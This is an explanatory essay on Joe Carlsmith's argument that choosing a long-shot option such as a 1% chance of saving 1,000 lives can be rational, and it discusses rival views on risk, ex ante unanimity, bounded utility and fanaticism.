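# Joe Carlsmith's "Why it can be OK to predictably lose" and the case for long-shot bets

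## The essay and the question it answers

"Why it can be OK to predictably lose" argues that an option that will probably achieve nothing, but would achieve a great deal if it succeeded, can be the right choice even for someone who will get only one try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the essay on his blog, Hands and Cities, on 18 March 2022 as *On expected utility, part 2*.

Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford. He worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy from 2019 to 2025, a period he looked back on in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He then joined the AI company Anthropic, and he helped write the constitution for its AI, Claude, as he said in a talk at Yale Law School (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026).

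The essay is the second of four that appeared within about a week and also circulate as one document, *On expected utility* (2022). Part 1, "Skyscrapers and madmen", came out two days earlier. It introduces expected utility theory and raises the question that part 2 tries to answer. Parts 3 and 4 work through the theorems that philosophers and economists usually cite in the theory's favour. Carlsmith had a personal reason for writing the series. He was thinking of basing large decisions about his own life on the theory, which seemed to require him "to predictably let people die, to predictably waste my time". People kept telling him that theorems supported it, but hardly anyone explained how the theorems worked, and he worried that he would be obeying the mathematics mainly because it was intimidating. Part 2 borrows some reasoning from the theorems but doesn't need their technical detail,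 so it can be read on its own.

In 2024 Vikram Balasubramanian edited the first two parts into a single guest essay for utilitarianism.net, an online introduction to utilitarianism. This version, Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's *Expected Utility Maximization*, keeps the arguments but changes some of the stories.

### Expected utility and the skyscrapers

The theory is expected utility maximization, or EUM for short. Someone who follows it does three things. They assign a probability to each possible outcome of each action open to them. They assign each outcome a number, its utility, which stands for how good the outcome is or how strongly they prefer it. Then they multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, add up the results for each action, and take the action with the largest total. In symbols, an action with n possible outcomes has the expected utility

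EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where each p is the probability of an outcome, given that you take the action, and each u is its utility.

Carlsmith's main example is a choice between two options. Option A saves one life for certain. Option B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise saves no one. If every life counts the same, so that saving 1,000 people is 1,000 times as good as saving one, the sums are short:

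EU(A) = 1 × 1 = 1

EU(B) = 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

B wins by a factor of ten, so it can still come out ahead if value doesn't scale exactly with the number of lives saved. Saving 1,000 people only has to be more than 100 times as good as saving one. EUM doesn't determine whether it is, because the utilities come from the person choosing. Someone who thought saving one life was better than saving a thousand could choose A and still maximize expected utility. Carlsmith mentions this possibility in part 1, but he doesn't value lives that way.

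Carlsmith and Balasubramanian apply the same numbers to a choice between charities. Charity A pays for intensive treatment that will save one patient. Charity B spends the same amount giving an existing drug to 1,000 people who have caught a new strain of a disease. Scientists think the drug has a 1% chance of working against the new strain, and it will work either for all 1,000 people or for none.

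Carlsmith pictures each option as a city to make the arithmetic visible. The city sits on a square with an area of 1, and each possible outcome occupies a plot in proportion to its probability. Each plot has a building as tall as the outcome's utility. Option A is a single-storey building that covers the whole square. Option B is a 1,000-storey tower on one hundredth of the land, and the rest is empty. EUM ranks cities by the total volume of their buildings, and B's tower has ten times the volume of A's building. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian suggest that A looks bigger to many people because the top of B's tower is up in the clouds, meaning that we are bad at grasping how much larger a thousand deaths is than one.

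That may well be part of it. But someone could see the full height of the tower and still prefer A because they care how much of the ground has anything built on it. They want to end up inside a building, and in city B they almost certainly won't. The drawing shows them that EUM measures volume, but they still need a reason to care about volume.

Defenders of expected utility theory claim that an ideally rational person chooses *as if* they were multiplying probabilities by utilities, meaning that some set of probabilities and utilities would yield the same choices. They don't expect anyone to actually do the calculations. The theory still rules out some preferences. If you prefer puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies, no assignment of utilities will fit, because the utility of puppies would have to be larger than itself.

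The second concerns the phrase "predictably lose". Carlsmith uses "lose" to mean ending up with an outcome you like less than one you could have had, and "predictably" to mean that this is probable but not certain. EUM rules out sure losses, and nobody in this debate recommends them. For example, if you pay a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for the original apple, you are three dollars down whatever happens. Option B, by contrast, has a 1% chance of a very good outcome.

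### What the long run can and can't justify

So in 99 cases out of 100, a person who picks B saves nobody, and someone who would have lived under A dies. Why would anyone pick B?

The usual first answer is that EUM leads to better results over time. If you choose B many times, with independent outcomes, you are practically guaranteed to save about ten times as many people as you would have by choosing A. This follows from the law of large numbers. As you repeat independent gambles of the same kind, your average gain per gamble becomes overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value of one gamble.

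With odds this long, though, B will probably need many tries to overtake A. A saves one life per try, so for the first 999 tries, a single success is enough to put B ahead. If the tries are independent, the chance that B has had no success after n tries is 0.99^n, which first drops below one half at the 69th try, where it is 0.4998. The table gives the chance that B has saved more people than A after a given number of tries. The middle column assumes that the tries are independent, and the right-hand column assumes that one hidden fact decides them all.

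| Tries | B ahead, independent tries | B ahead, one fact decides every try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 69 | 50% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Being ahead of A is also a much weaker result than averaging the expected ten lives per try. You would need roughly 38,000 independent tries to have a 95% chance of an average between nine and eleven.

Carlsmith calls this the "quick argument" and thinks it isn't good enough. One of his reasons is the right-hand column. His example is a version of B that saves the 1,000 people only if seven particular consecutive digits of pi are all odd. (The chance of that is about 0.8%, close to 1%.) The digits don't change between tries, so if any of the seven is even and you never find out, you can go on choosing B forever without saving anyone. Charity B's drug is an ordinary case with the same structure. If the drug is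 useless against the new strain, it will be just as useless in next year's shipment.

His other reason is that you may choose only once. Defenders of EUM think you should pick B even if choosing between A and B is the only thing you will ever do, and an argument about repetition can't support that. Careers are close to this case, because people can change them only so many times and may never learn whether their work made a difference. Carlsmith still thinks it can be worth spending a working life on preventing an existential catastrophe, one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, even if the risk is low and the work will probably turn out not to have mattered.

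A defender of the long-run argument can reply that the choices needn't be identical. Holden Karnofsky makes this point in *Expected Value*, on his blog Cold Takes. If you hold enough independent lottery tickets, their total payout will come very close to the sum of their expected values, even if their prizes and odds all differ. A life contains a great many separate decisions, and on this view each is like one of those tickets. You could even stop splitting restaurant bills with your friends and draw lots for who pays, since after enough dinners it would come out about even.

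This is a better argument than the one about repeating a single choice, and for small decisions I see little wrong with it.

 

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sets out the conditions the long-run argument needs in *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* (2018). The decisions must be more or less independent, earlier choices must not determine which later ones you face, and no single decision can have stakes far greater than all the others combined. Schwarz thinks the last condition is fairly realistic. It probably is for most decisions, but a career spent on existential risk severely violates it, because the stakes of the other decisions are too small to average out the result.

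Schwarz also gives a case in which repetition makes things worse. You have £1, and you value every extra pound equally. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and before each toss you may bet everything you have. Heads triples your money and tails loses it all. Every bet has a positive expected gain, so EUM tells you to accept every time. After ten tosses your expected wealth is about £58, because you have a 1 in 1,024 chance of holding £59,049 and otherwise have nothing. If you keep betting, you are practically certain to lose everything.

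Ray Briggs adds a more abstract objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. The law of large numbers makes it highly probable, but not guaranteed, that your average will be close to the expected value. This matters little in practice, but it points to a problem with the long-run argument, which favours B because choosing it repeatedly will very probably save more lives. By the same standard, A is better for a single choice, where it has a 99% chance of saving more lives, and it remains better for anyone who expects 68 or fewer independent tries. Someone who accepted EUM only because of the long run would therefore have no reason to accept it in the cases Carlsmith cares about, and some reason to reject it.

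One defense of long shots is that other people can supply the repetitions. If everyone who shares your values takes long shots, some will succeed, and you can think of yourself as one member of a large team. Carlsmith gives four replies to this in part 1. The first is that defenders of EUM want to recommend B even if nobody else will ever face such a choice, which is true but won't persuade a reader who doesn't already accept EUM. The second is that some people have no team, such as Bob, whose aim in life is to eat as many corn fritters as possible. The third is that arguments from collective effort get tricky once you know that the others won't do their part. The fourth is the strongest, because it applies even if the team exists and cooperates. The whole team may be working on a single bet, and adding people doesn't turn it into many bets. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading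 for Earth, and everyone who follows EUM joins the effort to deflect it, there is still a 95% chance that the whole effort will be for nothing.

### "Sometimes it's worth it"

The long-run argument offered a way to turn expected utility into actual utility, which here means lives saved. Without it, Carlsmith needs a reason to take B that holds for a single choice by someone who will probably fail. His answer, which he admits is unsurprising, is that what you get if you win is sometimes worth the risk of getting nothing. He thinks B is better than A because saving a thousand people matters enough to justify the risk of saving no one. He then gives three arguments to help readers feel the force of this, using coin flips, numbered balls and the wishes of the people in danger.

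He uses deliberately simple cases and argues only that B is better in theory, taking the 1% as given. Real estimates are less reliable, and he thinks people who hesitate to act on one may be responding to something it leaves out, such as how far it would move if they learned more. He still thinks people use EUM too little in practice. He also sets aside fanaticism, the view that for any sure good, however great, some tiny chance of a large enough good is better. The essay therefore doesn't settle whether defending B leads to fanaticism.

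Carlsmith's remaining caveat is that choosing a long shot doesn't justify quietly giving up on winning or no longer trying to improve the odds. If effort can raise the 1% to 2%, that is worth another ten lives in expectation. It also doesn't help to say afterwards that nobody expected the bet to work. Someone who takes option B and fails has still left a person to die whom they could have saved, and Carlsmith writes that having chosen reasonably is "little comfort" because the actual outcome is what matters.

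## One life for certain, or a 1% chance of saving a thousand

Carlsmith starts from choices that hardly anyone finds troubling and tries to show that they commit you to B.

### Coin flips

Few people would turn down a coin flip on the grounds that they will predictably lose. Option A saves one life for certain, while option C saves five people if a coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails. Carlsmith prefers C. He also prefers option E, which saves fifteen people on heads and nobody on tails, to option D, which saves five for certain. Option F saves fifteen people if two coins both land heads and otherwise saves nobody. It fails three times out of four, which may start to seem like predictably losing.

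But anyone with his preferences can end up with F one step at a time. Suppose you hold a ticket for A and pay a dollar to swap it for C. The coin lands heads, so your ticket is now worth five lives for certain. Someone then offers you a second flip, for fifteen lives or none. This is the choice between D and E, so you take E, which means you have played F.

This step relies on the Independence axiom, which says that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided the rest of the gamble is the same. F is a 50% chance of E, and C is a 50% chance of D. So if you prefer E to D, you should prefer F to C, and you already prefer C to A.

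Breaking the axiom can cost you money. Suppose you prefer E to D, but before the first flip you would rather hold C than F. You start with a ticket for F and pay a dollar to exchange it for C. If the coin lands heads, your ticket gives you D, and you pay another dollar to exchange that for E. So half the time, you spend two dollars to get what your original ticket would have given you. Philosophers call this a money pump.

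Carlsmith reaches B by extending the chain. Suppose you are always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and flipping a coin to save twice as many or none. Then saving one person is as good as a 50% chance of saving two, or a 25% chance of saving four, and after seven flips it is as good as a 0.78% chance of saving 128. B has a higher chance of success than that last gamble and would save more people, so B is better than A.

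He adds that the argument still works if you ask for somewhat more than double at each flip. But seven flips have to take you from one life to no more than 1,000, so you can ask for at most about 2.68 times as many lives each time (the seventh root of 1,000). His sample preferences don't show that you would accept so little, because you choose C over A for five times as many lives and E over D for three times as many. If you insisted on tripling every time, seven flips would take you to 2,187 lives, more than B offers.

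You could also choose A without being inconsistent. An expected utility maximizer who requires three times as many lives whenever the probability halves values a thousand lives at about 78 times one life. One percent of 78 is less than 1, so she should choose A. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian continue the chain from F by offering 30 lives for three heads. If they kept doubling, they would reach 480 lives for seven heads. That is well below 1,000, but a reader who accepted C and E might not accept the later doublings.

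Carlsmith has a fair answer to this. Unlike him, the person who insists on tripling thinks each further life matters less than the one before. Her objection isn't about predictably losing. He says the flips are mostly a reminder of how much more you value one outcome than another. So the argument relies on the equal value of lives to get all the way to B. The flips add that a small probability is no obstacle in itself, if you accept Independence.

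Many people's choices violate Independence, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in 1953. In one version of his paradox, you first choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. You then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. People often take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance in the second. But in each choice, both options share an 89% chance of the same outcome, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical, and according to Independence, what both options share shouldn't affect which one you prefer.

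In part 3 of his series, Carlsmith says this doesn't worry him much as an objection to how people *should* choose. He imagines God offering you lotteries over entire worlds, while you choose from outside them. Any fear or regret is then part of the prizes. If getting nothing hurts more when you could have had a sure million, the two "nothings" are different outcomes, and the usual pattern of choices no longer breaks the axiom. This accounts for people who want to avoid regret, but not for someone who expects no regret and simply thinks a guarantee is worth having.

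### Balls in an urn

Suppose Bob is dying, and you will save him if a fair coin lands heads. Saving him on tails instead would be just as good. Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to B. Suppose B saves its 1,000 people, including Bob, if you draw ball 1 from an urn with balls numbered 1 to 100. Now change the arrangement so that ball 2 saves Bob and ball 1 saves the other 999. Bob's chance is still 1%, so the new arrangement should be exactly as good as B. Move Sally to ball 3, John to ball 4, and so on until every ball saves ten people. You will now save ten people for certain, which is better than saving one. If none of the moves changed how good the option was, B is also better than A.

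In the skyscraper picture, the moves take floors off the top of B's tower and lay them on the empty land, until the whole city is ten storeys high. Someone who cares how much of the ground has anything built on it will say that this made the city better. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a theory on which such a person can be perfectly rational. It is called risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. You begin with the utility of the worst outcome and then add each possible improvement on it, weighted according to your chance of doing at least that well. If the outcomes run from worst to best as u₁, u₂, … uₙ, then

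REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

where P₂ is the probability of getting u₂ or better, and so on. The function r stands for your attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example is an imaginary woman called Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%. The table shows how Rhoda would score the options if she valued every life equally.

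| Option | Expected lives saved | Rhoda's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 life for certain | 1 | 1 |
| C: 50% chance of 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| D: 5 lives for certain | 5 | 5 |
| E: 50% chance of 15 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| F: 25% chance of 15 | 3.75 | 0.94 |
| B: 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |

Rhoda strongly prefers A to B. She would choose B only if its 1% chance were of saving more than 10,000 people. Moving Bob to ball 2 gives a 2% chance of saving at least one person and a 1% chance of saving 998 more, so the score is 0.02² × 1 + 0.01² × 998 = 0.1002. This is slightly better than B's 0.1 because the chance of saving somebody has doubled. After 99 moves, with one person on each of the other balls, you are certain to save someone and the score is 1.09. When every ball saves ten people, the score is 10. Rhoda agrees that this final arrangement is better than A, but she denies that it is only as good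 as B.

Rhoda rejects separability, the condition that how you rank what happens in one place, person or state doesn't depend on what happens in the others. She doesn't mind which ball has which outcome. Saving all 1,000 people scores 0.1 on ball 2, just as it does on ball 1. The story about Bob and the coin supports swapping outcomes in this way, since he is the only person in it. The urn argument assumes more, because it moves one person from a large group to another ball. This makes no difference only if saving Bob is worth the same however many others you save with him, and whatever happens on the other balls.

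Even some expected utility maximizers would disagree with the first half of that. If the utility of saving a group is the square root of its size, moving Bob raises the expected utility from 0.316 to 0.326. Rhoda values lives equally, so her disagreement must be with the second half, which decision theorists call the Sure-Thing Principle. In part 3, Carlsmith shows how much this principle implies. If every group of possible states is separable from the rest, and a technical continuity condition holds, the value of an option must be a sum of separate values for each state. If you also don't mind swapping outcomes between equally likely states, you are maximizing expected utility. So Rhoda could reasonably complain that the urn argument assumes most of what she disputes.

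The two-dollar money pump doesn't work on her. She prefers C to F, but she also prefers D to E, so if the first coin lands heads, she keeps her five lives. She will risk lives on a coin flip only if winning would save four times as many, and she makes the same choice before and after the first flip.

Other sequences of choices do cause her trouble. Buchak accepts that someone like Rhoda would be irrational if she took whatever looked best at each step, since she could end up with less than she could have had for certain. But Rhoda could predict her later choices and plan around them, or she could settle on a plan and stick to it. The first policy has a drawback, which Ray Briggs showed with a case based on Allais's lotteries. Rhoda turns down free information that comes with a small bonus, because she knows the information would change her later choice. She could have taken the bonus and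 still made the choice she now wants. Buchak replies that Rhoda could never choose both at any one time, since she can't now choose what her later self will do. If you think a person can bind her later self, Rhoda should stick to a plan, and she loses nothing. Carlsmith considers a similar defence only for people with circular preferences. He says that more complicated money pumps are available in their case, but leaves the details to others.

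It may matter whose risks Rhoda is taking. In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) distinguishes choices that affect yourself from those that affect other people, and argues that we should reject risk aversion in the second kind. Buchak disagrees, arguing in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* that attitudes to risk do bear on whether to support a charity that does a little good for certain or one with a small chance of doing a lot. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's version of the urn suggests one way to support Snowden's view. In their version, the thousand people are castaways, whom a pirate captain will rescue if you draw the right ball. Each castaway has the same 1% chance of rescue before and after the moves. If none of them minds which ball saves them, it is hard to see why Rhoda should mind on their behalf.

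### A thousand people drowning

Carlsmith's last argument is based on the wishes of the people in danger. A thousand people are drowning. A saves one of them, chosen at random, so each person has a 0.1% chance of living. B raises that chance to 1%, so they all want you to choose B. The argument relies on ex ante unanimity, also called ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if everyone affected has better prospects under it before the outcome is known.

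This argument is much harder for Rhoda to resist. If she were drowning, she would want B too, because she gives a 1% chance of living a hundred times as much weight as a 0.1% chance. If all thousand people in the water shared her attitude to risk, they would all want B, yet she would choose A from the shore.

The principle also helps with the person who insisted on tripling. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) point to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If you respect ex ante unanimity and rank options by the expected value of their outcomes, you have to value outcomes by adding up people's utilities with fixed weights. With equal weights and equal benefits, saving 1,000 people is 1,000 times as good as saving one. Someone who thinks it is only 78 times as good has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

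Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would give up the principle, at least in some cases. In their example, two children, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and a stranger called Teresa can give them both one of two medicines. On a scale where full sight is 1, the first medicine leaves each child at 0.8. The second leaves one child at 1 and the other at 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one who does better. The second medicine has the higher expected value for each child, at 0.825. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever ends up worst off, so if she knew which child would end up at 0.65, she would choose the first medicine, whether it was Adam or Bill. Since she knows what she would choose with full information, she should choose it now, even though the second medicine is a better prospect for both children.

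In the drowning case, by contrast, you would choose B if you knew that ball 1 was coming up, and A if you knew that it was any other ball. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when full information wouldn't always favour the same option. Their concern for whoever ends up worst off wouldn't count against B in particular either, because B never leaves one person better off than another, while A saves one and lets 999 die.

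They also raise a more general doubt about agreement that depends on ignorance, and this one does apply. Suppose you know that A would save Sally, who is nearest the boat. She then has a 100% chance of living under A and 1% under B, so she wants you to choose A. Everyone else has no chance under A and 1% under B. People no longer all agree, even though only their knowledge has changed. Philosophers discuss such cases as a question of identified and statistical lives.

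Carlsmith doesn't think it should matter whether you know whom A would save. If it did, everyone in the water should be willing to pay a lot beforehand to stop you from finding out. You should probably pay too, so that you could still do what they all want. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian also argue that giving each of the thousand people an equal chance of being the one you save can't be worse than saving one arbitrary person for certain. B is better than the equal chances, so it is also better than saving Sally.

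This is persuasive if you are asking which option is better overall. But Sally can still say that she has a stronger claim than anyone else, because choosing B takes 99 percentage points off her chance of survival and adds only one point to each other person's. If you compare people's claims one at a time, she wins, but she would also win if B had a 1% chance of saving a million people, which is hard to accept. Carlsmith is also right that her complaint has nothing to do with predictably losing. If each person's 1% chance under B were independent of everyone else's, you would almost certainly save several people, and Sally would have the same complaint.

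The case for B faces a further difficulty if A would save whoever is nearest the boat and nobody knows who that is. Sally may be that person, so her chance of being saved under A is 0.1% if we describe her as "Sally" but 100% if we describe her as "the person nearest the boat". *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is not completely defined. If B has to improve everyone's prospects under every description of them, the principle no longer supports B here. This problem doesn't arise so easily with a truly random draw that hasn't happened yet.

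Carlsmith also harshly criticizes people who choose A. He suspects them of wanting to "be someone who saved someone's life", even though that makes everyone ten times less likely to live. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine this kind of motive in *On the desire to make a difference*. They distinguish wanting the world to be better from wanting to make a big difference yourself, and show that these desires can favor different choices if you dislike risk in the difference *you* make.

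In one of their cases, a coin flip determines how good the world will be if you do nothing: 10 on heads and 0 on tails. You can add 10 either way, which gives a world worth 20 or 10. Or you can add nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, which gives a world worth 10 or slightly more than 20. The second option is better for the world, because both options have the same chance of a 10, but the second has a chance of slightly more than 20 where the first has an equal chance of only 20. But you may choose the first if you want to be sure of having made a difference.

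Greaves and colleagues consider whether a wish for a meaningful life could justify this. They answer that if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, it makes little sense to seek it in a way that conflicts with benevolence. They don't claim that the wish to make a difference is morally wrong, since benevolence may not be the only thing that matters.

They also show that people who each want to be sure of having saved someone can do worse as a group, and the same point can be made about B. Imagine a hundred shipwrecks with a thousand people at each, and a hundred rescuers who each choose between saving one person for certain (A) and a 1% chance of saving a thousand (B). One ball is drawn from a hundred numbered balls, and each rescuer's B succeeds on a different number. The rescuers save 100 people if they all choose A, and are certain to save 1,000 if they all choose B, although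 99 of them will then have saved nobody. A rescuer who wanted to be sure of having saved someone would still choose A.

But not everyone who chooses A in the original case has this motive. When there is only one shipwreck and nothing else is uncertain, saving more people always means that more survive, so your choice doesn't show whether you are being cautious about the number you save or the number who survive. Rhoda may worry about how many people will die and not care who rescues them. If she could agree on a plan with the other 99 rescuers, she would want them all to choose B.

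## Tiny chances of enormous gains, and Pascal's mugging

The coin-flip argument still applies after seven flips. If you are indifferent at every doubling, then after thirty flips you are indifferent between saving one person for certain and having about a one-in-a-billion chance of saving about a billion people. If the prize is a few people larger, the gamble is better than saving one person for certain. The thirty-third flip needs 8.6 billion people, more than are alive today, so from then on you have to imagine larger populations, but the reasoning is the same.

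This reasoning leads to fanaticism, the preference for a tiny chance of a large enough good over any sure one. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defends this preference for every finite sure good and every probability above zero, even when the sure good is saving a billion lives and the probability is one in 10¹⁰⁰. The larger good can also be finite.

Carlsmith derives fanaticism from an unbounded utility function, meaning that for every outcome O there is an outcome O′ so good that you would rather have a 50% chance of O′, and otherwise nothing, than O for certain. Likewise, there is an O″ so good that you would rather have a 50% chance of it than O′ for certain. By Independence, a 25% chance of O″ is better than a 50% chance of O′, which is better than O. After n steps, you prefer a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of some outcome to O for certain, and 1 in 2ⁿ eventually falls below any given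 probability. Carlsmith calls this a "red flag", because every good argument for EUM is also an argument for fanaticism if utility has no ceiling. He still wants to judge those arguments on their merits.

People who turn down B can still face this problem. The person who insisted on tripling preferred A to B, but she would give up one sure life for about a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 206 trillion people (3³⁰). Rhoda, who squares her probabilities, would accept the same odds if she could save more than 10¹⁸ people. Beckstead and Thomas (2020) point out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that a theory like hers shrinks the weight of a tiny probability but never to zero, so a large enough prize always outweighs a sure gain.

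### A mugger and an urn

In Nick Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), a mugger stops Blaise Pascal in an alley but has forgotten his weapon. He asks Pascal to hand over his wallet anyway, in return for a much larger payment the next day. Pascal doesn't trust him. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely Pascal thinks it is that he will keep his word. Pascal says one in ten quadrillion, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the money in his wallet is worth about one happy day. He would be giving up one day for an expected hundred, so he hands over the wallet.

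Carlsmith notes that Pascal faces an adversary, and that his probability of one in ten quadrillion is made up as well as small. Both give him ways to refuse. The mugger chooses the reward after hearing Pascal's odds, so he can always promise enough to outweigh them. Pascal could reply that the more the mugger promises, the less he believes him. If Pascal's confidence falls as fast as the promise grows, no promise will be large enough. He might also refuse because paying once would attract more muggers.

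These replies don't apply to a fair draw. Suppose an urn holds ten quadrillion balls, exactly one of them is red, and drawing it guarantees you the 1,000 quadrillion days. Nobody is manipulating you, and the odds come from counting balls. If you value every happy day equally, EUM still implies that you should pay. The only feature left is that you will predictably lose, which Carlsmith says originally seemed to him to be the key problem with fanaticism.

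### A ceiling on utility

Carlsmith agrees with the common view that 1% isn't a "pascalian" probability, but in part 1 he says he doesn't know how to tell which probabilities are. His best guess at the time was "something about bounded utility functions", but he hadn't worked it out and added, "I don't expect to like it." Utility is already bounded in the theorem he proves in part 3, because he assumes a finite number of possible worlds and gives the best of them a utility of 1.

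A simple bounded function shows what he might gain and what he might dislike. Let the utility of saving n people be

u(n) = n / (n + 1,000,000)

For small numbers this is almost proportional to n, but it never reaches 1, however many people you save.

| Option | Expected lives saved | Expected utility, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 life for certain | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: 1% chance of 1,000 | 10 | 9.99 |
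| One-in-a-billion chance of 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million lives for certain | 1 million | 500,000 |
| 50% chance of 8 billion | 4 billion | 499,938 |

Someone with this function prefers B to A by nearly the full factor of ten. She also prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people, and no larger prize would change her mind. So far, these are the results Carlsmith wanted.

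But if she saves one of the trillion people at random, each has a one-in-a-trillion chance of living. The gamble gives each of them a one-in-a-billion chance, which is 1,000 times better, so they all want her to take it. She refuses, which violates ex ante unanimity. Carlsmith asks why people who choose A over B call it helping, and the trillion people could ask him the same question.

Choosing a different bounded function won't remove the conflict. With any ceiling on value, some probability is so small that no prize offered at those odds is better than saving one life for certain. But if the group in danger is large enough, a gamble that saves everyone with that probability gives each member a better chance of survival than the certain rescue of one person. Harsanyi's theorem already implied this conflict, because an equally weighted sum of people's utilities has no ceiling if the number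 of people is unlimited. A bounded view must therefore give up unanimity in some cases, and so lose the most persuasive of Carlsmith's three arguments for B, at least as a general principle. He could keep the argument for small groups, but he would need to explain why it fails for larger ones.

The last two rows of the table imply that someone who can save a million people for certain should refuse to risk them on a fair coin, even if heads would save everyone on Earth. This is awkward for a different reason, since the gamble involves no tiny probability to be suspicious of. Beckstead and Thomas make the same objection to bounded views in general.

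You could raise the constant in the formula from a million to ten billion. She would then take the coin flip, but she would also give up the certainty of saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 1.2 billion people. The same constant determines both how much she will risk on a coin flip and how small a chance she will accept, so fixing one problem brings back the other.

### The devil's offer

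Beckstead and Thomas show that this trade-off doesn't depend on EUM. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. You accept. He then offers a hundred years, with the probability cut by another 0.1%, and so on. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you predictably die soon after.

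You can respond in three ways. If you think each trade is an improvement, and that a chain of improvements leaves you better off, your view is *reckless*, which is Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical. If you think that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for even a slight drop in probability, your view is *timid*. Or you can deny that betterness is transitive, and hold that every trade is an improvement but the last ticket is no better than the first. Carlsmith objects to this last option in part 3, complaining that a person with circular preferences isn't trying to move the world in any direction.

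Beckstead and Thomas have a good argument against timidity. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 people. Someone redesigns the machine to save 10,000, except that 1% of the time it malfunctions and saves only 999. That is surely better. The next redesign saves 100,000, or 998 if the machine malfunctions. After a thousand redesigns, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people when it works and nobody when it malfunctions. Your chance of saving anyone has fallen from 10% to 9.9% in exchange for a larger prize, and a timid person must at some point refuse this kind of trade. To refuse it, she has to reject one of the redesigns, even though each saves ten times as many people when the machine works and only one fewer in the unlikely case that it malfunctions.

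Recklessness has its own problems, and the best known is the St Petersburg gamble. You flip a fair coin until it lands heads and win 2ⁿ units of utility if that takes n flips. Each possible value of n adds one unit to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. The gamble is therefore worth more than any prize you could win from it. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every reckless view, whether or not it uses expected utility, allows a gamble like this.

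A reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any guaranteed finite good. In Wilkinson's example, you can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of letting infinitely many people live blissfully in the far future. Wilkinson's fanaticism favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

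Carlsmith's axioms don't fit well with infinite goods. One of them, Continuity, implies that if you prefer heaven to cookies and cookies to mud, you would take cookies for sure over a gamble with a small enough chance of heaven and mud otherwise. Carlsmith concedes that someone who values heaven infinitely may break this axiom, and says that infinities complicate everything in his essays.

### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

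Wilkinson knows his conclusion sounds strange, but argues that the alternatives are worse. One of his objections is that people who reject fanaticism may have to reverse their preference when only the scale changes. For example, the bounded function above ranks a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people above saving one person for certain. But when both numbers are multiplied by 100,000, it ranks saving 100,000 people for certain above a 1% chance of saving 100 million. Wilkinson finds this incoherent if every life has the same value, since the two choices have the same structure.

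Wilkinson's better-known argument adapts an objection that philosophers first raised against the view that we should maximize average welfare. On that view, you might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether to have a child. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism can end up in the same position.

Suppose you apply the bounded function, with its original constant of a million, to the number of good lives in all of history. You can add one good life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of adding a trillion. You should take the gamble only if more than about a billion people have already lived good lives, because as that total grows, the value of one extra life shrinks faster than the value of the enormous prize. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, so your decision could depend on whether 1% of them had good lives, even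 though nothing you do can affect them.

You could avoid this by counting only the lives you save yourself, but then you would be cautious about your own contribution instead of about how the world goes. The rescuers at the hundred shipwrecks were cautious in this way when each insisted on saving someone.

The Egypt argument relies on a form of separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it should still be better when you add the same distant events to both. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines Beckstead and Thomas's version, which uses distant galaxies, and finds that the principle proves too much. Take a lottery W, in which you flip a coin until it lands heads and create 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives depending on how many flips that takes. Lotteries X and Y have the same odds as W, but every prize is one life smaller. W is clearly better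 than either, so by separability, W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

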